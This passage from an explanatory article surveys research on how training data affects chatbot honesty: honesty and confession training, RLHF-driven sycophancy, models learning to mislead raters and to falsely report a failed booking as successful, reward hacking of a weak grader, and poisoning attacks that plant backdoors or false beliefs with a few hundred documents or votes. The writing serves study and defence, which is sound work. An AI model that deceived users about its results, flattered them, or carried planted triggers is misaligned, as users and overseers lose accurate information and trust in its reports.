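| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The second row corresponds to honest human demonstrations. Its training answers were all correct, and the model never learned to admit ignorance. This training also lowered accuracy from 100 to 87.7 per cent on a separate set of 1,000 questions that the original model could answer.

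The methods that taught the model to admit ignorance also made it decline questions it could answer. On a different set of questions, the model trained with Multisample declined nearly a quarter of those it had previously got right. Ratings of its general helpfulness barely changed. Researchers disagree about how well this kind of training generalises to new questions. Yang and colleagues found that it transferred to three other question sets, whereas *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that such fine-tuning often generalises poorly, and uses reinforcement learning instead.

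Under these methods, a contractor who knows the capital of a district in Belize may have to write "I don't know" because the model can't reliably name it. This would be a lie if she were speaking for herself, but she is writing the chatbot's answer, so it is honest by the same standard that allows her to write "I'm an AI".

### Answers the model would have given anyway

A training example can be true when the chatbot says it, and within the chatbot's knowledge, without making the chatbot more honest. In December 2025 Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the example of a dataset of easy questions, such as whether mice or elephants are larger. A model that already answers "elephants" won't become more honest by training on that answer. Marks concluded that honesty training works, and carries over to new situations, only if it includes cases in which the model would otherwise have been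 dishonest.

The arithmetic of next-token training also implies that a model learns most from honest answers it was unlikely to give. The training penalty for a correct token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, and the push towards that token is proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.99 the push is 0.01, and at p = 0.2 it is 0.8, eighty times as strong.

Marks was commenting on three 2025 papers on self-reports, in which researchers train a model to say truthfully what it has just done. They hope that a model that learns to admit small faults will also admit serious ones. The papers differ in how much dishonesty their training had to correct.

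Li and colleagues trained a model to answer simple factual questions falsely half the time, and then to admit the falsehood when asked. According to the summary by Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) in *Split Personality Training*, the model then admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. But Marks reported, in a result unpublished at the time, that when the researchers kept the honest admissions and dropped the training in false answers, the effect on later tests was about zero. Before any training, the model had already reported honestly on these questions every time. The admissions seem to have taught honesty only when the rest of the training encouraged the model to lie.

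Wang and colleagues, from Marks's own group at Anthropic, trained models to report deception they had actually committed. In five test settings unlike the training data, the average honesty rate rose from 27 to 52 per cent. Three of the settings used models deliberately trained to lie. A model that had learned to lie about one subject became less likely to do so after honesty training on unrelated subjects. Of the three papers, this one gives the clearest evidence that training on honest answers can make models more honest elsewhere, though the models still lied in almost half the tests.

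The same group tried to give the model a block of text reserved for the truth. They trained it to write in an unusual style inside the block, and in one variant trained it to lie in its normal answers while telling the truth in the block. Neither attempt did better than training the model to be honest in its normal answers and then asking it to write the block. A model that had learned to lie about something also lied about it inside the block.

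In OpenAI's "confessions" work, Joglekar and colleagues apply the idea on a larger scale. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession saying whether it followed its instructions. Another model judges the confession's accuracy, which is rewarded separately from the main answer, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. OpenAI added this to its ordinary reinforcement learning, then tested GPT-5-Thinking in situations that tend to bring out faults, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model already confessed fairly well without the training and did slightly better with it.

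Marks doubts that this improvement came from greater honesty. When OpenAI's researchers examined the missed confessions from before and after the training, they traced the failures to confusion or ambiguity and found no deliberate omissions. Marks thinks the model probably learned to write more thorough confessions, which is useful but different from becoming more honest. OpenAI researchers replied that the model probably hadn't just learned to please its grader, because the tests used a different judge, with different questions, from the one in training. They did not rule out a gain in honesty.

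They also pointed to an experiment that fits Marks's condition better. During training, a model learned to fool a weak grader about how many words it had put on each line. The grader caught fewer and fewer of the wrong answers, yet the share of wrong answers that the model confessed to rose to 100 per cent. Nobody had yet run the same training without the confessions, so it is hard to say how much of the honesty came from the confession training. One of the OpenAI researchers expected the model to confess much less without it, but Marks did not expect its confessions to decline.

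Dietz and colleagues trained a second "honest persona" in a small set of add-on weights that switch on only after the main answer, to review it for faults. Out of a similar concern, they kept only examples of faults that the model had really committed and was aware of, because training it to confess to imaginary faults would teach it to match surface patterns. They tested the method on a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases and to deny doing so. This model had never admitted to exploiting them, but with the honest persona switched on, it flagged 96.6 per cent of the affected answers and wrongly flagged under 5 per cent of the clean ones. Training on faults from the ordinary Llama worked as well overall as training on the altered model's own, so the examples apparently don't have to come from the model being corrected. The researchers trained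 each version only once.

All these experiments except OpenAI's rely heavily on models that someone had trained or told to misbehave. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied existing dishonesty instead. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, so the models contain the information. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write questions on such subjects, took 90 test questions from those a Qwen3 model answered least accurately, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

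The honesty training used unrelated subjects. Some examples paired an instruction to deceive with an honest answer, and others showed the model admitting to a deception in its previous turn. In both cases the model had a reason to be dishonest, as Marks's argument requires. This training was among the methods that most reliably increased truthful answers, along with showing the model several truthful answers first and having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format. None of the methods removed the falsehoods completely.

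Such an improvement doesn't prove that the honesty of the examples caused it. Any further training might weaken a model's censorship, just as learning about Bergadena disturbed what a model had stored about Milan. A fair test would compare the model with the same model trained on a similar amount of ordinary chat. If ordinary chat helps about as much, the developer has loosened a restriction rather than taught the model a general habit of telling the truth. Other kinds of training, such as training on answers the model disbelieves or on examples of beneficial traits, can also have broad effects.

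### Rewriting one honest answer

Suppose a contractor gets the question about how long an opened jar of baby food keeps, and writes this:

> I always threw ours out after two days, or straight away if my daughter's spoon had been back in the jar. I'm not sure about the ones with meat.

She is sincere and careful, and leaves out nothing she knows, but her answer still needs work as a demonstration. The mention of a daughter has to be removed because the chatbot has none. The two days are a family habit, but the question was about a limit. The contractor could rewrite the answer to resemble answer B, which gives the limit and the warning about the spoon in words that would be true whoever said them.

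The contractor's doubt about meat is honest, but it reflects what she knows, not what the model knows. She or the developer should ask the model about meat ten times and check the answers. If it is right nearly every time, she should look up the figure and include it, because "I'm not sure" would teach the model to hide what it knows. If it is right about half the time, the answer should give the figure with some doubt. If it is never right, the answer should say that the model doesn't know and send the parent to the label, even if the contractor has since found the figure.

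The question may need changing too. If the model already answers the plain question correctly, the new version will teach it little. It would learn more from a question on which it tends to give way, for example from a parent who writes that the jar has been open for two weeks, smells fine, and surely doesn't need throwing out. For a model that reliably knows the general limit but not the one for meat, the contractor might then write:

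> I'd throw it out. Two weeks is well past the usual limit of one to three days in the fridge, and food can be unsafe even when it smells fine. I don't know the exact limit for jars with meat, so it's worth checking the label on the next one.

Ordinary users can't choose the training questions, but they sometimes see the chatbot make a mistake. A parent who sees it give answer A, marks that answer down and writes the correct limit in the comment box has supplied an honest answer to a question the model got wrong.

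## Sincere ratings that reward false answers

A parent who believes answer A may sincerely give it a thumbs-up. People who rate a chatbot's answers often know too little about the subject to judge them, and they can rate an answer without looking anything up. A company that trains on these sincere ratings can end up with a chatbot that tells parents to keep baby food for two weeks.

### How a small majority becomes the usual answer

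Suppose 60 per cent of raters sincerely prefer A. Some of them believe it, and others doubt the figure but like the tone. To match their choices, the reward model has to score A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. RLHF then multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(0.405/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. If the reference model gave A 10 per cent of the time and B the rest, its odds of giving A were 1 to 9. They rise to about 6.4 to 1, so the trained chatbot gives A about 86 per cent of the time.

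With β = 0.2 the figure would be 46 per cent, and with β = 1 it would be 14 per cent. Which answer the majority prefers matters even more than β. If 60 per cent of raters had preferred B, the chatbot with β = 0.1 would give A about once in 500 answers.

This calculation assumes that the chatbot gives only A or B, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, that training reaches its ideal solution, and that no other part of training rewards the truth. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice.

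A real chatbot can also word its answer in countless ways. Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes agreement with the user more common in general. In simplified notation, the effect of the first small amount of optimisation is:

d(share of agreeing answers)/d(1/β) = Cov(s, r) = p(1 − p) × (r_agree − r_other)

Here s is 1 if an answer endorses what the user believes and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the answer's reward. The covariance is over the reference model's answers. A share p of these agree with the user, r_agree is their average reward, and r_other is the average reward of the rest. Agreement therefore becomes more common at first whenever agreeing answers score higher on average, even if raters strongly like some corrections. In the baby-food example, the formula gives an increase of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.405, or 3.6 percentage points, for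 the step to β = 1. The exact increase is 4.3 points.

### What raters preferred

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this pattern in real ratings. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

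The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the worker's choice for 71.3 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But the workers also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, and no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

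Truth and agreement conflict when the user is wrong, so Sharma and colleagues tested that case separately. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Some answers agreed persuasively, some briefly corrected the user, and some corrected the user and explained why. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the brief correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

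Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The misconception belonged to an imaginary user, so the raters had no reason to flatter themselves. They couldn't always tell which answer was right, and the researchers didn't let them look it up.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed along with ratings. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. In a separate test, however, choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest out of up to 32 attempts reduced other forms.

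### More convincing without being more correct

A model can also raise its ratings by making its false answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human raters and questions whose answers the researchers knew. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. The researchers trained each model with RLHF and had people judge 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after.

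For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and one trained on judgements from people who had assessed similar arguments with no time limit. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study mostly ran two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

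| Task and source of reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. The raters had a financial reason to be sincere, because a correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, and they used the full three minutes allowed for each question. After RLHF, the reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the tests the raters thought of. A chatbot trained this way might keep the two weeks in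 answer A and add an invented survey of refrigerated jars.

Three minutes is little time to check a long passage, and more time would presumably have helped some raters. But Wen and colleagues note that the crowdsourced ratings that companies use often come from untrained people who spend about a minute on each.

### When the user cannot see the failure

Users' ratings may be easier to exploit than paid ratings, because a chatbot has some information about the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

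In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real user in that position would believe the chatbot and give a sincere thumbs-up, and the company might train on that rating before the user found out there was no ticket.

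In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use. Williams and colleagues set it up so that only 2 per cent of the users would reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because the chatbot can give different people different answers here, a small group's sincere ratings can determine what that group hears, without the majority that A needs in the baby-food example.

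As a safeguard, the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings, but learned instead to talk users out of booking at all.

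No real people took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks beyond false answers to a model's indifference to whether its answers are true. It compares Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b with versions trained with RLHF, and concludes that this indifference emerges systematically when training closely follows the preferences people express. An indifferent model may still answer a question about baby food correctly, but only as long as people prefer the correct answer.

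### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained itself in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

In the first post, the company said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which pushed the model towards overly supportive but disingenuous answers. In the second, it said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that users' feedback can favour more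 agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small share of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy and relied on the encouraging numbers. Those users were presumably sincere, but the trial measured only whether they liked an answer in the moment.

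The posts don't show how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues class OpenAI's account with evidence that is mostly observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. But the account fits the worked example. Ratings that mildly favour agreement can do little damage while a stronger signal opposes them, and much more once a developer weakens that signal.

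### How strongly raters favour agreement

Raters who prefer agreement are often right, because a user who says something true should be told so. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a language model to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On two sets of examples, this grader matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time.

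They applied it to three sets of ratings: Sharma and colleagues' sample of comparisons by Anthropic crowdworkers, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which people from five countries compare four answers at a time. Each margin below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
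|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims of fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims of fact | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these ratings only weakly support the view that people teach models to flatter them. In all three collections, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree.

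The weak average still leaves room for a large effect. When the two answers differed in agreement, both the crowdworkers and voters on Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time. That is just under the 60 per cent that made A the usual answer in the worked example, although agreement in these data was often deserved, whereas A is false. The 23-point margin on Chatbot Arena is more worrying because it concerns users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the ratings, so they can't say how much of either margin would carry over into a chatbot's answers.

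They suggest that the collections differ partly because raters understood their task differently. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment presents the choice in terms of values.

They also found other sources of sycophancy. In one experiment they trained a small Llama model on ratings from an AI judge instead of people. An AI-written rubric for "social harmony" favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. Training on 20 rubrics for values of this kind produced undeserved agreement in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for rubrics that favoured the opposite values. Placing a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising undeserved agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points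 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Some ratings may not report a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a related worry about changes in the rater's state, which might include a parent's tiredness, and proposes an audit to detect them.

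### What users know that a model does not

A company that ignored its users' feedback would lose corrections it can't easily get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to improve faulty answers with and without feedback. For one test, they planted errors in good answers to hard questions, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic. For example, they swapped a name or reversed a condition. An AI wrote the feedback at three levels of detail.

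| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "This is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down with no comment is closest to the second row, and a comment that gives the right figure for baby food is closest to the last row. For the smaller model, the full correction produced about three times as much gain as the complaint alone.

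In a second test they used complaints from 1,000 real conversations, leaving out those that only reflected one person's taste. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the user's complaint and 70 per cent without it. Qwen3-8B did so in 53 per cent with the complaint and 26 per cent without.

They then took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better answer. In the real conversations, it picked the fixed answer 34 per cent of the time when Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers and 54 per cent when Qwen3-8B did. The judge tended to overlook errors that the writing model couldn't find unaided, and to favour changes of style. A company that replaced user feedback with an AI judge could therefore miss the errors its chatbot can't find by itself.

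The results from real conversations need some caution because the researchers counted a problem as solved if the new answer did what the user had asked. If a parent wrongly complains that three days is far too short, a chatbot that gives in and says two weeks would count as having solved the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this measure an approximation, and it agreed only weakly with human checks. The planted errors don't have this weakness, because the feedback on them was correct by design.

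They also didn't train a model on the feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had done so in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, with mixed results. They took conversations in which users had complained, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two older open models on the rewrites. When the complaints came from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with ChatGPT models, one of the two, Vicuna-7b, scored 6.86 on a set of short questions if the rewrites had used the complaint and 6.38 if they hadn't. On a harder set drawn from real requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaint and 28.0 without it. It had scored 26.0 on that set before this training, so training on the complaints made it slightly worse there.

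The prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. On one site, many of them came from users who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and thanked the chatbot when it complied. Their praise was sincere, but a company that trained on it would reward the chatbot for breaking its rules.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that studies like this one underrate feedback because they rely on automatic judges. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score their trained models, so the objection may explain part of the poor result, but it doesn't affect their finding about praise. It seems safest to treat a specific complaint as a lead to check, and to be much more careful with approval.

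### Making a sincere rating more accurate

Raters could check the answers before they rate them. In the worked example, if one in six of the people who preferred A read the label on the jar and switched to B, the split would be even and the chatbot would go back to giving A 10 per cent of the time. If one in three switched, the chatbot would almost never give A.

Two experiments indicate how much accurate ratings could help. Sharma and colleagues had a model told to be sycophantic write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, then used a reward model to pick the best. With the Claude 2 reward model, about 75 per cent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. With a hypothetical reward model that always prefers the truth, about 25 per cent were, presumably because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation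 the Claude 2 reward model scored also helped, but much less. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of raters' approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

Extra time alone may not be enough. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on data from people who had no time limit, and wrong answers from the model trained with it still fooled raters 65 per cent of the time. The correct answers to the same questions came from groups of three to five people who also had no time limit, but they read the passage and answered for themselves, whereas the raters assessed an argument for one side. A parent may likewise do better to find out how long baby food keeps before reading either answer.

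The evidence on whether expertise helps is less direct. Sharma and colleagues call for methods that go beyond the unaided ratings of non-experts, but they didn't test experts. Wen and colleagues' programming raters were students with Python experience, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. A food-safety inspector would probably do better on baby food, where knowing one figure is enough to judge the answer. Removing inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, doesn't replace expertise, because someone who has always believed the figure is two weeks will rate consistently.

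A company could also ask people to rate separately how much they like an answer and whether it is true. Suppose 60 per cent like A better, but 90 per cent of those who check say B is the true one. The score for liking puts A ahead by 0.405, and the score for truth puts B ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.197. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, B wins when truth gets more than about 16 per cent of the weight. The parent who likes A's friendly tone could then say so without endorsing its answer of two weeks. But if most of the people asked about truth also believe A, the truth score will favour A as well.

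## How far one person's false input reaches

The effect of one user's false votes depends more on the amount of honest input on the same point than on the total amount of training data. A single false vote among thousands has almost no effect, but a persistent user can outvote everyone else on a question that few people ask.

### One vote among many

Suppose 70 per cent of honest raters choose answer B, the correct one about baby food, and a share d of all raters vote against their own judgement. If the dishonest raters have the same mix of beliefs as everyone else, 70 per cent of them know that B is right and vote for A. The other 30 per cent believe A, and so vote for B. B's share of the votes is then:

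0.7 × (1 − d) + 0.3 × d = 0.7 − 0.4d

If one rater in ten is dishonest, B still gets 66 per cent of the votes, and it loses its majority only if more than half of raters are dishonest. A single false vote among 1,000 changes the result by a tenth of a percentage point.

RLHF can magnify such changes. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the drop from 70 to 66 per cent makes the trained chatbot give A about six times as often, though A is still rare, rising from about once in 4,800 answers to about once in 760.

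Saboteurs do more damage when they agree on a target. If 70 per cent of honest raters favour B and every saboteur votes for A, B's share of the vote is 0.7 × (1 − d), where d is the proportion of raters who are saboteurs. B loses its majority once d reaches about 29 per cent. An organised protest might reach that share on some questions, but one user can't. Close votes are easier to overturn. If honest raters favour B by only 52 to 48, saboteurs need to make up only about 4 per cent of raters.

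### One person on a rare question

Now suppose the question is about jars of rabbit purée, and only three parents have rated the answers, all honestly choosing the true one. A fourth user asks the question ten times and votes for the false answer each time. The true answer now has 3 votes out of 13, or 23 per cent. A reward model that fits these votes scores the false answer higher by ln(10/3), about 1.2, which is a bigger lead than B got from its 70 per cent majority.

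In practice the reward model also learns from ratings of similar questions, so honest votes about other jars might limit the damage. They would help least with a falsehood about something the rest of the data doesn't cover, such as an invented animal.

### What a few hundred false votes changed

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests how far such votes can change a model. The researchers simulated a user who could only write prompts and give the model's own answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The false votes supported claims about a made-up animal called the wag, false financial news such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index, and computer code that switches off a standard security check. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were false votes and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The main results are for Zephyr-7B,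 an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers cross-checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B.

| Subject of the false votes | Chose the falsehood when offered two options | Effect on free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) | Returned to its old answers |
| Financial news | 81% (34% before) | Returned to its old answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | Insecure in 60% of solutions |

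The votes changed the model's choices from a list much more than its free answers. For the animals and the news, free answers stayed the same even with 2,000 false votes among 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false votes among 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16 per cent of free answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and only had to learn to produce it more often.

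Adding honest votes on other subjects did little to help. A hundred false votes about financial news were enough for a measurable effect, and when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the falsehood 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all favour the same claim, while most of the ordinary ones concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. Similarly, the three honest parents were still outnumbered no matter how many people rated answers about carrots.

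The training method also mattered. The results above come from a method that trains the chatbot directly on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers. With direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers, the researchers report only 11 per cent for the two-option questions and 5 per cent for free answers. They call the effects comparable, but 11 per cent is far below 51 or 65 per cent.

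A commercial pipeline may also use a separate reward model, paid raters and filters, and the false votes would probably be much less than 1 per cent of the total, the lowest share in the dilution test. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate the safeguards companies may have. The experiment therefore shows that someone who casts a hundred or more false votes on one subject could affect a model if a company trained on them unfiltered, but it gives no reason to think that a parent who once clicks the wrong button would.

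Programming assistants have a similar weakness, because some of them learn from the suggestions that users accept or correct. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) rebuilt two such systems and used false feedback to make them suggest vulnerable code and advertisements to other users. One of the two looked up earlier users' corrections when answering instead of training on them, so false input could affect its answers without changing the model.

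### What 250 documents did

Published text reaches a model by a different route, and one person can write a lot of it. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of very different sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch and put 100, 250 or 500 false documents into the training data.

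Each false document contained some ordinary text, then an unusual trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model that had learned the pattern wrote normally unless a prompt contained the phrase, in which case it produced gibberish. Security researchers call such a hidden response to a trigger a backdoor. The backdoor failed with 100 false documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

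This is consistent with dilution, because a trigger phrase is an extreme case of a rare question. It hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so more clean text adds almost nothing that conflicts with the planted pattern. Clean text does dilute a false page about baby food, because it includes correct pages on the same subject.

In two other tests, Souly and colleagues again found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

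Some accounts made the result sound much broader. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that this amount of data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". Two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), had written "regardless of model size or training data volume" in an announcement with the same title as the paper. In Fortune, however, Nolan (2025) made clear that the behaviour depends on a specific phrase.

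The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and all the models wrote normally without the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can ruin any model. Anthropic described the planted behaviours as low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

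General damage seems to depend on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted data with clean models of the same design. They measured perplexity, which is higher the less well a model predicts a text, and found that the loss of quality on clean text roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

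Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, and ε is the corrupted share of the training data. C and a are numbers fitted to the results, and they vary with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues were studying overall damage, so they used larger corrupted shares than the backdoor experiments do.

Souly and colleagues hadn't tested whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor could survive this training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, and that it was more effective in the larger ones. In their main experiments, false text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, about 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. Some effect remained at 0.0005 per cent, close to the amount in those documents.

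Opinions that don't depend on a trigger may be harder to plant. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a model trained without it. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced these figures to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. Smaller models kept more of the bias, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors.

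One person has more influence through demonstrations than through web pages, because companies train on far fewer demonstrations. One paid writer could produce ten in a day. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten false examples in a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 planted a bias that appeared in 38.8 per cent of targeted tests and less than 1 per cent of the time on other tasks. The first figure is an average over 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

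### False medical information

In the baby-food question, the danger is a wrong answer to an ordinary request, rather than to one containing a trigger phrase. The closest test is a 2025 medical study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them. They added it to copies of The Pile, a public training dataset with over 14 million references to those topics, and trained models on the altered copies.

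In the first versions, misinformation replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant material in one of the three fields. The models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects, so false input on one subject may affect a model's behaviour on others. When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001 per cent of the training data, over 7 per cent of answers still contained incorrect information. Not all of those errors were due to the planted text, because a clean model would also make some mistakes, but TechSpot doesn't give a clean model's error rate.

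NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, says the researchers injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. TechSpot mentions LLaMA 2 only in an estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version would take 40,000 articles. TechSpot's account is more plausible, since outsiders can't repeat GPT-4's pretraining.

That estimate assumes that the false share must stay the same as the training data grows. If Souly and colleagues' result also applied to medical facts, far fewer false articles might be enough. But medical falsehoods compete with a great deal of honest text on the same topics, while gibberish after a trigger phrase does not. Neither study shows which rule applies to a false claim about food safety in a very large model.

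### Filters and limits

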